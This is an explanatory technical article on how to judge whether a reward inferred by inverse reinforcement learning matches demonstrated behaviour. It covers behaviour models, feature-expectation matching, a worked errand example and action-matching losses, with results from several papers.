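# How to measure whether an inferred reward matches demonstrated behaviour

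## What is compared when a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the aim is to find one under which the observed actions of a person, animal or machine make sense. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first treated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They intended it for learning skills from experts and for finding out what natural systems are optimising.

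The applications since then vary widely in size. In one described by Arora and Doshi (2018) in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers inferred a reward over 24 features from a pilot's recorded flights, and a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from it. In another, a team working with Google Maps data used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, know of no larger published application to a real-world setting. They add that economists have long pursued the same aim under the name dynamic discrete choice, and have arrived at much the same mathematics.

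### The problem forwards and backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states $s$, the situations an agent can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone;
- a distribution over starting states;
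- a reward function $r(s,a)$, which in some versions also depends on the next state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

For a driver crossing a city, the state might be the current junction, the action might be a turn, and the reward might be the negative of the number of minutes the next stretch of road takes.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions. The value of a policy from a state $s$ is the discounted total of rewards that it earns on average:

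$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value in each state, and $Q^{*}$ denotes its Q-values.

In Arora and Doshi's definition of the inverse problem, the input is a Markov decision process without its reward function, together with a set of trajectories from a demonstrator, the agent under observation. The output is a reward function that "best explains" the trajectories. Nearly all the difficulty in judging the result arises because the definition doesn't specify what makes one explanation better than another.

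Behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions, is often simpler than inferring a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains its weakness with a robot that must drive across a city as fast as possible and has only an expert's example routes to learn from. A cloned policy may have learned to turn right at a particular junction, but it gives no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that has instead learned a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route there. Inverse reinforcement learning is used in the hope that the reward will still apply in places where the recorded actions do not.

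### Getting from a reward to actions

Demonstrations are actions, while an inferred reward is a table of numbers or a function that produces them, so the two can't be compared directly. Comparing them requires an assumption about how a demonstrator with a given reward would act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model and stress that every method has one. The behavioural model turns a candidate reward into predicted actions, which can then be compared with the recorded ones.

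The assumption affects which reward is inferred, because several pairs of a reward and a way of planning can generate the same behaviour (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*). Someone who steps out in front of a car may care little about collisions, or may care a great deal but look only a second ahead.

The simplest behaviour model is perfect optimisation, in which the demonstrator always takes a best action. Each observed choice then requires the chosen option to have at least as much reward as every alternative. People often make mistakes, and a single mistake can leave no nontrivial reward that satisfies all these constraints. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives this as the reason for building randomness into the model, so that imperfect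 demonstrations are treated as unlikely instead of impossible.

Boltzmann choice is the most popular way of doing so, according to *Human irrationality* (2021). An action's probability rises exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a')\big)}.$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, whatever their value. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of anything but a best action shrinks to nothing and the model turns into perfect optimisation. In between, only differences in value matter: an action worth one unit more than another is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely. (Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ therefore changes no prediction.)

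The same formula works for whole courses of action. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ of everything the person could have demonstrated:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(c')\big)}.$$

Here $r(c)$ is the total reward of option $c$. The observer chooses the set $\mathcal{C}$, because nobody gave the demonstrator a list of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the set can lead to a wrong inference.

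The randomness in the formula doesn't have to mean that the person makes mistakes. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust derive, the person chooses perfectly every time, but the observer misses part of what went into the choice, such as the rain or a sore foot. If the unseen part follows a bell-like distribution called the extreme value distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices, with $1/\beta$ as the scale of the unseen part. In problems with many steps, this version uses a slightly different Q-value that takes future randomness into account, but for a single choice the two versions agree. Whether people actually choose in a similar way is a separate question.

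### Many rewards for one behaviour

Specifying how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward is not enough to determine the reward. If the demonstrator is assumed to optimise perfectly, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy earns the same and is therefore optimal. Gammelli and colleagues show this for rewards that are weighted sums of features, which are measurable properties of a state or action. When all the weights are zero, any expert meets the condition of doing at least as well as anyone else. Ng and Russell had already identified this "degeneracy", the large set of rewards for which the observed behaviour is optimal, as a key issue.

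Boltzmann choice rules out the zero reward in most cases, because if all actions have equal value, it predicts uniformly random actions, and few demonstrators act like that. But different rewards can still explain the same behaviour. For any behaviour in which every action has nonzero probability, Rawat and Rust set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. With $\beta = 1$, this reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it only re-describes the behaviour and in general differs from the reward that produced it.

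### Two questions, and two kinds of test

So whether the inferred reward reproduces the behaviour is a separate question from whether it is the demonstrator's reward. According to Skalse and Abate, the importance of the second question depends on why the reward is being inferred. It does not fundamentally matter to someone who wants a machine to imitate an expert, as long as the inferred preferences help the imitation, but it is what matters most to someone who wants to understand what the demonstrator is after.

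An example of the second purpose comes from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little over the years. A model that only summarised how Danes buy cars under that tax would be of little use for predicting what they would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that instead estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to compute outcomes under other tax rates. Those predictions could have been wrong if the estimated preferences fitted the past purchases but were not the buyers' actual preferences. More generally, Gleave and Toyer warn that two rewards may imply the same actions in every state the demonstrator visited but different actions in states the demonstrator did not visit.

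If the inferred reward and the behaviour model are both right, the predicted behaviour will match the demonstrations, apart from chance variation. A match does not prove that the reward is right, as the logarithm recipe shows. Since a mismatch may come from an error in the behaviour model, it does not prove that the reward is wrong either.

The question a test can answer depends on whether the tester knows the true reward. In a constructed test, researchers specify a true reward, generate demonstrations from it, hide it from the method, and then compare the inferred reward with it. With human data, researchers have only the actions. Arora and Doshi prefer to measure error as the value lost, under the true reward, by acting on the inferred reward. They acknowledge that this measure can be used only when the true reward is known.

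Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on a method that computes reward from distances in a curved space. The constructed test uses Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell close to objects of two particular colours has a reward of +1, a cell close to the first colour alone has −1, and all others have 0. Because they knew this rule, they could plan with each inferred reward and measure how much true reward the resulting policy gave up. For the human test, they took 26 walking paths through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, fitted rewards to 18 of them, and held back four for the final test. They measured how far simulated walks strayed from the real ones, on average and at the end point. A strongly curved version of the method did best in both settings. It lost the least true reward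 in Objectworld, and its simulated walks in the museum were closest to those of the four test visitors, whose true rewards are unknown.

Kim and colleagues' study shows that a method can predict behaviour better while inferring a similar reward. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and also used existing data from 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method lets the demonstrator's planning depth vary from state to state. On episodes not used for fitting, its most probable action matched the participant's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. Yet the reward it inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method. Most of the improvement seems to have come from a better account of how people plan, though a reader who saw only the accuracy figures might have credited the reward.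 The designers of both tasks wrote a score that participants were asked to care about, but participants may also have cared about other things.

Constructed tests have their own weakness, because the designer also chooses how the simulated demonstrator behaves and can make it behave exactly as the method assumes. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ observably from data made this way.

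### The errand example

The criteria are easier to compare in an example small enough to work by hand. Each day a commuter walks home past a bakery and a newsagent and can stop at neither, only the bakery, only the newsagent, or both. One stop is pleasant, but two make the commuter late, which is much worse than not stopping at all. An observer watches for many days and sees the commuter stop only at the bakery on half of them and only at the newsagent on the other half. For each day, the observer records two features, "bakery visited" and "newsagent visited", as 1 or 0.

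| | No stop | Bakery only | Newsagent only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery visited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Newsagent visited | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of observed days | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **True reward** | 0 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Swapped reward | −8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This example is a very small Markov decision process. Each day consists of a single choice among four options, so discounting has no effect, the Q-value of an option is its reward, and the value of a policy is its average reward per day. The example is also a constructed test, because the table lists the true reward.

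Under Boltzmann choice with the true reward and $\beta = 1$, the commuter would make each single stop on about 42% of days, go straight home on about 16%, and make both stops roughly once in 19,000 days. With $\beta = 5$, the commuter would go straight home on only about one day in 300. The commuter never does so in the observed days, and so looks like a near-perfect optimiser who is indifferent between bread and newspapers.

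The true reward, like the one in Objectworld, depends on a combination of features. Visiting either the bakery or the newsagent alone is good, but visiting both is terrible, so adding a fixed value for each visit cannot reproduce the reward.

The three candidates in the lower rows illustrate different ways an inference can go wrong. The zero reward is the degenerate solution described above, which assigns every option the same value. The additive reward gives each feature a weight of 1 and adds them up. It differs from the true reward in a single entry, but that error makes the commuter's worst option the most attractive. The swapped reward exchanges the true values of "no stop" and "both". Like the true reward, it ranks the two single stops highest, but it assigns the wrong values to the two options the commuter was never seen to choose.

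## Matching feature expectations

The observer's records in the errand example reduce to two averages: the commuter visits the bakery on half of the days and the newsagent on half. One way to judge an inferred reward is to plan with it and check whether the resulting behaviour has the same averages. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) built a method on this criterion and proved a guarantee for it, which Gammelli and colleagues still teach in their 2026 textbook.

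### The guarantee

Suppose that every state $s$ has $k$ features, collected in a vector $\phi(s)$ with entries between 0 and 1. (Features of actions work in the same way.) The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted feature totals that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\right].$$

This is a list of $k$ numbers. In the errand example the commuter's feature expectations are (½, ½).

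Now assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. The weights are constants, so they can move outside the average, and the value of a policy becomes

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

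An approximate match gives an approximate version of this result. Write $\mu_E$ for the feature expectations of the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ (the E stands for "expert"), and suppose that the learner's policy $\pi$ comes within a distance $\epsilon$ of them. Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)| &= |w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E| \\
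&= |w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)| \\
&\le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \\
&\le 1\cdot\epsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line replaces each value with weights times features, and the second collects the terms. The third follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The last line holds because the length of the weight vector is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1.

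If a learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, its value under the true reward is at most $\epsilon$ lower than the demonstrator's. The derivation doesn't use the actual weights, so the learner doesn't need to know the true reward. The demonstrator doesn't need to be optimal either, because the bound only compares the two policies.

### Guessing a reward, planning, and guessing again

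Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and can compute the best policy for any given reward. Their method is a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for these weights, add its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

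The loop ends with a list of policies. For any true weights, at least one policy on the list is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the demonstrator, but which one depends on the weights. A person can inspect the list and choose. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) points out that any such mix can be turned into a single policy that randomises at every step and has the same feature expectations.

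A simpler "projection" version replaces the search in step 2 with geometry. It keeps track of one point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mix, and uses the arrow from there to the demonstrator as its guess:

$$w = \mu_E - \bar\mu.$$

After planning with $w$, the algorithm moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and the new policy's feature expectations. A feature gets a positive weight if the demonstrator collects more of it than the current mix of policies does, and a negative weight if less.

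Both versions stop after a number of rounds that grows roughly with $k/\big((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2\big)$. Zahavy and colleagues recognised the projection version as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general optimisation method from 1956. They added steps that take weight off policies poorly chosen in earlier rounds, so that the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

In practice the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from a limited number $m$ of demonstrated trajectories. Abbeel and Ng prove that the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

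$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 100 after discounting. For 64 features and a 95% probability of coming within 10 of the demonstrator's value, the formula gives $12{,}800 \times \ln 2560$, or about 100,000 trajectories.

This count covers demonstrations only and takes the transition probabilities as known. That assumption can matter a great deal, according to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026). The paper constructs two-step problems in which the learner knows the reward exactly but not where the actions lead. In these problems, even a learner who can try actions and ask the demonstrator for advice along the way needs a number of rounds that grows in proportion to the number of states.

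### The gridworld and the driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng first ran a test on a 128 by 128 grid with a randomly generated true reward. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward and otherwise carried none. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction.

With the same number of features and discount factor as in the calculation above, the learner needed only a few trajectories, rather than 100,000, to approach the demonstrator's value. Three simpler methods needed far more. One copied the demonstrator's action wherever it had a record of one and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region, and never reached the demonstrator's level because their rules were too coarse to express the demonstrator's policy. The comparison somewhat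 favours the loop because it scores the best policy on the final list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward, which a real user doesn't have.

The second test had no true reward. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, so avoiding a crash sometimes meant leaving the road. Fifteen features recorded the car's position across the road and its distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds of the loop, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection. The collision and position figures below can be read as shares of driving time.

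| Style | Collisions: demonstrated / learned | Weight on collisions | Time in one position: demonstrated / learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 / 0.0001 | −0.0767 | right lane, 0.598 / 0.604 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 / 0.1332 | +0.2340 | right lane, 0.470 / 0.576 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 / 0.0000 | −0.1056 | right lane, 0.706 / 0.745 |
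| Right lane nasty: drive beside the road, return to hit cars | 0.0600 / 0.0569 | +0.1079 | off road right, 0.706 / 0.733 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.0600 / 0.0542 | **+0.0094** | middle lane, 1.000 / 1.000 |

The learned driver looked like it was driving in the demonstrated style in all five cases. The features also matched well, though least closely for the nasty style. Most of the weights made sense too, since collisions were penalised in the two nice styles and rewarded in the two nasty ones.

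The middle-lane style is harder to interpret. A driver who ignores other cars should have a weight of zero on collisions, but the weight behind the learned policy is slightly positive, a small bonus for crashing. The loop probably produces this bonus because, in both versions, the weights point from the closest mix found so far towards the demonstrator. A positive weight on collisions therefore means only that this mix crashed less often than the demonstrator. The bonus hardly matters in the simulator, because the weight on the middle lane is 0.8126, about 86 times as large. On a single-lane road, where the lane weights could not separate one action from another, the bonus might determine what the car does.

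Abbeel and Ng write that their method "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Its guarantee depends only on matching the features.

### A perfect match that behaves differently

In the errand example, consider a learner who makes both stops on half of the days and goes straight home on the other half. This learner visits the bakery and the newsagent on half of the days each, so the feature expectations are (½, ½) and the gap between these and the commuter's is zero. But the learner's behaviour doesn't match the commuter's on any day. Under the true reward, the commuter earns 1 per day, while the learner earns ½ · 0 + ½ · (−8) = −4 per day on average.

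The projection version produces this same policy if it starts from "no stop", whose features are (0, 0). The first weight vector is (½, ½), which rewards each visit with ½, half the additive reward. Under this reward, making both stops is best, with features (1, 1). The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through (½, ½), so the algorithm stops there with a half-and-half mix of the two policies and a distance of zero. The remaining weight vector is (0, 0). An observer who reads the reward off the weights gets either one that makes the commuter's worst option look best or one that ranks all options equally.

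This is consistent with the guarantee, which assumes a reward linear in the features. Under the additive reward, the learner earns ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1, the same as the commuter. Many other policies also have the same feature expectations. Suppose someone goes straight home on a share $p$ of the days, makes both stops on an equal share, and splits the remaining days evenly between the single stops. Their feature expectations match the commuter's exactly for every $p$ from 0 to ½, but their true value is $1 - 10p$.

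The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists this ambiguity as a general weakness of matching features. Gleave and Toyer add that many weights can lead to the same feature expectations. They break the tie with the maximum entropy principle, which picks the most random policy that matches them. Here that policy takes each of the four options equally often and earns −1.5.

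Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Viano and colleagues compared two learners in a small artificial problem with a huge number of equally good policies. One tried to copy the demonstrator's actions, and the other used estimated values to match only the demonstrator's return. The second reached the demonstrator's return much faster, although its trajectories came no closer to the demonstrator's during training. Matching the return is enough for someone who only wants good performance, but it is not evidence that the behaviour matches, and neither is matching features.

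### When the reward depends on something unmeasured

Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that the features can only approximate. If the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward, the learner's loss grows at most in proportion to the largest error in any state. They call this graceful degradation, a description that fits when the errors are small.

The approximation errors are not small in the errand example. Even with a constant added to the weighted sum (which changes nothing, since every policy collects the same constant), the best approximation undervalues the two single stops by 2.5 each and overvalues the other two options by 2.5 each. The commuter takes only the undervalued options and the learner only the overvalued ones, so the errors add up to 5, the whole difference between 1 and −4.

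*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners who see only some of the relevant features. In one example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy heads right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. Its mirror image heads left and does the same between the first two. Both policies spend the same time in the middle cell, so the learner can't tell them apart, but they earn exactly opposite rewards.

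Their measure of the danger is the *teaching risk*. Let the matrix $A$ turn the true features into the ones the learner sees, and scale the true weights $w^*$ to length 1. The teaching risk is

$$\rho = \max_{\,Av=0,\ \|v\|\le 1} w^*\cdot v,$$

the most that a unit change in features can alter the reward while remaining invisible to the learner. If the learner matches all visible features perfectly, the loss is at most $\rho$ times the distance between the two policies in the full set of features. In the row of cells $\rho$ equals 1, its maximum, because the only cell the learner recognises has a reward of zero.

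Haug and colleagues then gave learners random partial views of a 20 by 20 grid with 100 features. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many did well even at fairly high risk, especially when later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, so the bound is pessimistic. Computing $\rho$ also requires the true weights, so a teacher who knows them can use it to decide which feature to explain next, but an observer trying to infer them cannot.

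### The choice of units

A set of features can contain everything that matters and still mislead if the units are wrong. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, give a counterexample with two features of equal weight. The demonstrator collects none of the first feature and an amount $\mu_{E,2}$ of the second. The learner matches the second feature exactly and falls short by $\epsilon$ on the first. Now suppose that the true reward applies its weights to the same features in other units, which multiply the first by $\lambda_1$ and the second by $\lambda_2$. The learner's value as a fraction of the demonstrator's is then

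$$\frac{V(\pi)}{V(\pi_E)} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{E,2}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\mu_{E,2} = 1$, the learner gets 99% of the demonstrator's value if the units agree. If the first unit is off by a factor of 100, the learner gets nothing, and if it is off by a factor of 1,000, the learner loses nine times what the demonstrator gains. The feature gap, measured in the learner's units, is 0.01 in all three cases.

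The guarantee is still correct, because changing the units amounts to changing the weights, and these weights violate its assumption about their size. But a learner who doesn't know the true weights can't check that assumption. Weights can also be very unequal. In a sailing problem that Neu and Szepesvári use as a test, one weight is −1 and another is −100,000.

They also ran the margin version of the loop on a 10 by 10 grid with five features, and measured the squared difference between learned and demonstrated action probabilities. The average error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 after a random linear transformation that still allowed the true reward to be expressed, and 0.247 when they added noise to the features. Their own method, which adjusts the reward until the predicted actions fit, had errors of 0.005, 0 and 0.016 in the same three cases. The comparison favours their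 method because, unlike the loop, it minimises this error. The loop's results varied a lot between runs, so the effect of noise is clearer than that of the transformation.

One remedy is to rescale the features automatically. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses feature matching to train language models. A frozen copy of the model turns each text into a vector of internal activations, and training pulls the average vector of the model's answers towards that of a reference answer. The method "whitens" the vectors, which evens out the scale of all directions so that a few don't dominate the comparison. Leaving this step out was one of the two most damaging changes the paper tested. Whitening keeps the choice of units from affecting the comparison, but it can't show which differences matter to the demonstrator.

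### Adding features

One could object that the observer in the errand example should have recorded more features. Abbeel and Ng note more generally that a linear reward is hardly a restriction when the set of features is rich enough, and no restriction at all when there is a separate feature for every state and action.

Adding a third feature, "both visited", works for the commuter, because the true reward then becomes linear, with weights 1, 1 and −10. The commuter's features become (½, ½, 0), and only the commuter's own policy matches them. Starting again from "no stop", the projection version still selects "both" first, but its next weights are (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), which make a single stop best. However, the weight of −10 exceeds the limit in the guarantee, so a small remaining gap in the features can produce a gap in value about ten times as large.

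Using more features increases the amount of data needed. In the 128 by 128 grid, using one feature per cell instead of one per region raises the number of features from 64 to 16,384. For the same accuracy as before, the formula gives about 44 million trajectories instead of 100,000. The gridworld result suggests that the real need is much smaller, but Abbeel and Ng also found that their learner needed fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which regions carried a reward. With one feature per cell, matching features is also the same as matching how often the demonstrator visits each state, and the learner can no longer apply what it learns about one cell to its neighbours.

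More features don't always add information. Jelassi and colleagues replaced their feature network of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion and got similar results. Even a network with random weights did only modestly worse than the original. Their results also show that a model can do well on a task without matching features closely. On coding problems, their model answered 54.8% correctly, and one trained by reinforcement learning to pass unit tests answered 53.5%. But the second model's feature mismatch was 0.442, compared with 0.258 for the first and 0.361 before training.

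Wrong weights can also go unnoticed. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a method that infers another agent's reward as part of a larger optimisation. In one test, the researchers fixed three weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. These weights applied to the features that the behaviour exercised least, and the error barely reduced performance, so a good score in that test is not evidence that the three weights are right.

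### Later forms of the criterion

The guarantee uses the demonstrator's features but not their actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) accordingly gives the learner only feature vectors. This is like learning to drive from a video that shows the car's movements but not the driver's hands.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) aims to match the whole distribution of returns, not just their average, and includes a variant for rewards that are linear in known features. This stricter target would help with the errand example. If the return is the number of visits, the commuter gets exactly one every day, while the learner who alternates between making no stops and making both gets zero or two, so their returns have the same average but different distributions.

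Other work has tried to make matching cheaper. Each round of the original loop solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, which *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) describes as quite expensive in large environments. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, avoid the repetition with successor features, which are the feature totals that a policy can expect from a given state and action onwards. The learner estimates these totals while it practises, subtracts its own from the demonstrator's, and uses the difference as the direction of reward:

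$$w \;\propto\; \mu_E - \mu(\pi).$$

This is the vector from the projection version, but the learner updates it continually and improves its policy a little at a time, without ever solving for the best policy under a fixed guess of the reward.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. The learner saw a single demonstration, without the actions, and learned its features during training. Its average return, on a scale from a random policy to the demonstrator, was 16% higher than that of the competing methods. Features trained to predict the next state worked best.

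The paper acknowledges that the features must be rich enough to express the demonstrator's reward, and that nobody can generally ensure this without inside information. It predicts that learned features will be rich enough and cites the high returns as support. Those returns show that the features sufficed to perform these ten tasks, but not that the method found the demonstrator's reward, because the method doesn't produce a lasting one. It takes the reward from the direction of the difference between the learner's features and the demonstrator's. That difference shrinks as the learner gets closer to matching the demonstrator, and at a perfect match it is zero and has no direction.

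## Matching actions state by state

The learner who alternates between no stops and two stops passes the feature test because that test compares only averages. Comparing actions reveals the mismatch, since the commuter always makes exactly one stop and this learner never does. This kind of test plans with the inferred reward to produce a policy, called the induced policy, and compares it with the demonstrator's choices in each state.

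### Three measures of agreement

Arora and Doshi describe learned behaviour accuracy, the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs in which the induced policy picks the demonstrated action. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a simulated robot that watches two guards patrol a hallway and then has to get past them unseen. The robot needs to predict the guards rather than imitate them, so the share of their moves it predicts correctly is close to what matters for its task. But two versions of the method reached similar accuracy and had different success rates. The faster version got the robot past the guards in about 65% of runs when it could see the whole hallway, while the slower one, which often ran out of time before settling on a reward, never exceeded 40%.

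Another measure is the share of states in which both policies have the same best action, counting every state once, whether or not the demonstrator visited it. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) reports this share. Computing it requires the demonstrator's best action in every state, which researchers normally know only in constructed tests.

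Both percentages treat an action as simply right or wrong. Neu and Szepesvári compare probabilities instead:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_E(s)\,\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $d_E(s)$ is the share of time that the demonstrator spends in state $s$. With real recordings, they estimate both by counting. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for two deterministic policies that disagree everywhere.

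The errand example has a single state, so $d_E = 1$. The alternating learner's probabilities are off by ½ on each of the four options, so its loss is 4 · ¼ = 1. A learner that takes all four options equally often is off by ¼ on each, so its loss is 4 · 1/16 = 0.25.

| Learner's policy | Days with the same choice as the commuter | Squared loss | True value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the commuter's | 50% | 0 | 1 |
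| Bakery every day | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| All four options equally often | 25% | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| No stop or both, half each | 0% | 1 | −4 |

Both measures correctly rank the alternating learner last. But even a perfect copy of the commuter's policy agrees with the commuter on only half of the days, because it can't predict which shop the commuter will pick. The squared loss identifies the perfect copy, but it wrongly ranks the learner who chooses at random above the one who visits the bakery every day, although the random learner loses 2.5 per day and the bakery learner loses nothing.

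### Tuning a reward until the actions fit

The direct way to reduce the squared loss would be to adjust the action probabilities themselves, which amounts to behaviour cloning. Neu and Szepesvári adjust the weights $w$ of a reward instead, and leave it to planning to turn the reward into actions. Each round has four steps:

1. Plan with the current reward to get the Q-values.
2. Turn the Q-values into action probabilities by Boltzmann choice.
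3. Compare these with the demonstrator's probabilities.
4. Change the weights in a direction that reduces the loss.

The last step depends on how the probabilities respond to each weight. A weight changes the Q-values directly, and it can also change which policy is optimal. Neu and Szepesvári prove that for almost all weights the optimal policy can stay fixed in the calculation. If the reward is linear in the features, the derivative of $Q^*(s,a)$ with respect to weight $k$ is then $\Phi_k(s,a)$, the discounted amount of feature $k$ that an optimal policy collects after action $a$ in state $s$. It follows that

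$$\frac{\partial \pi_w(a\mid s)}{\partial w_k} = \beta\,\pi_w(a\mid s)\Big(\Phi_k(s,a)-\sum_{b}\pi_w(b\mid s)\,\Phi_k(s,b)\Big).$$

Raising a weight makes an action more likely if the action leads to more of that feature than the average action does.

Many sets of weights produce the same policy, and the size of a step in the weights depends on the units of the features. The natural gradient avoids this dependence by measuring each step by how much it changes the policy.

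Neu and Szepesvári tested the method on the 10 by 10 grid from the previous section. Moves succeeded 70% of the time, and the data consisted of ten runs of 100 steps each. The table repeats that section's mean losses and adds the standard deviations (in brackets) and results for the plain gradient. "Max margin" is the margin version of Abbeel and Ng's loop.

| Features | Natural gradient | Plain gradient | Max margin |
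|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0473 (0.1476) |
| Linearly transformed | 0 (0) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.0702 (0.0228) |
| Perturbed by noise | 0.0163 (0.0165) | 0.1377 (0.3428) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

Both gradient methods minimise this loss, which favours them over max margin. A smaller bias favours max margin, because its entry is for the best policy from its first 100 rounds. The comparison between the two gradient methods is fairer. The plain gradient did slightly better with the original features but more than eight times worse with the noisy ones.

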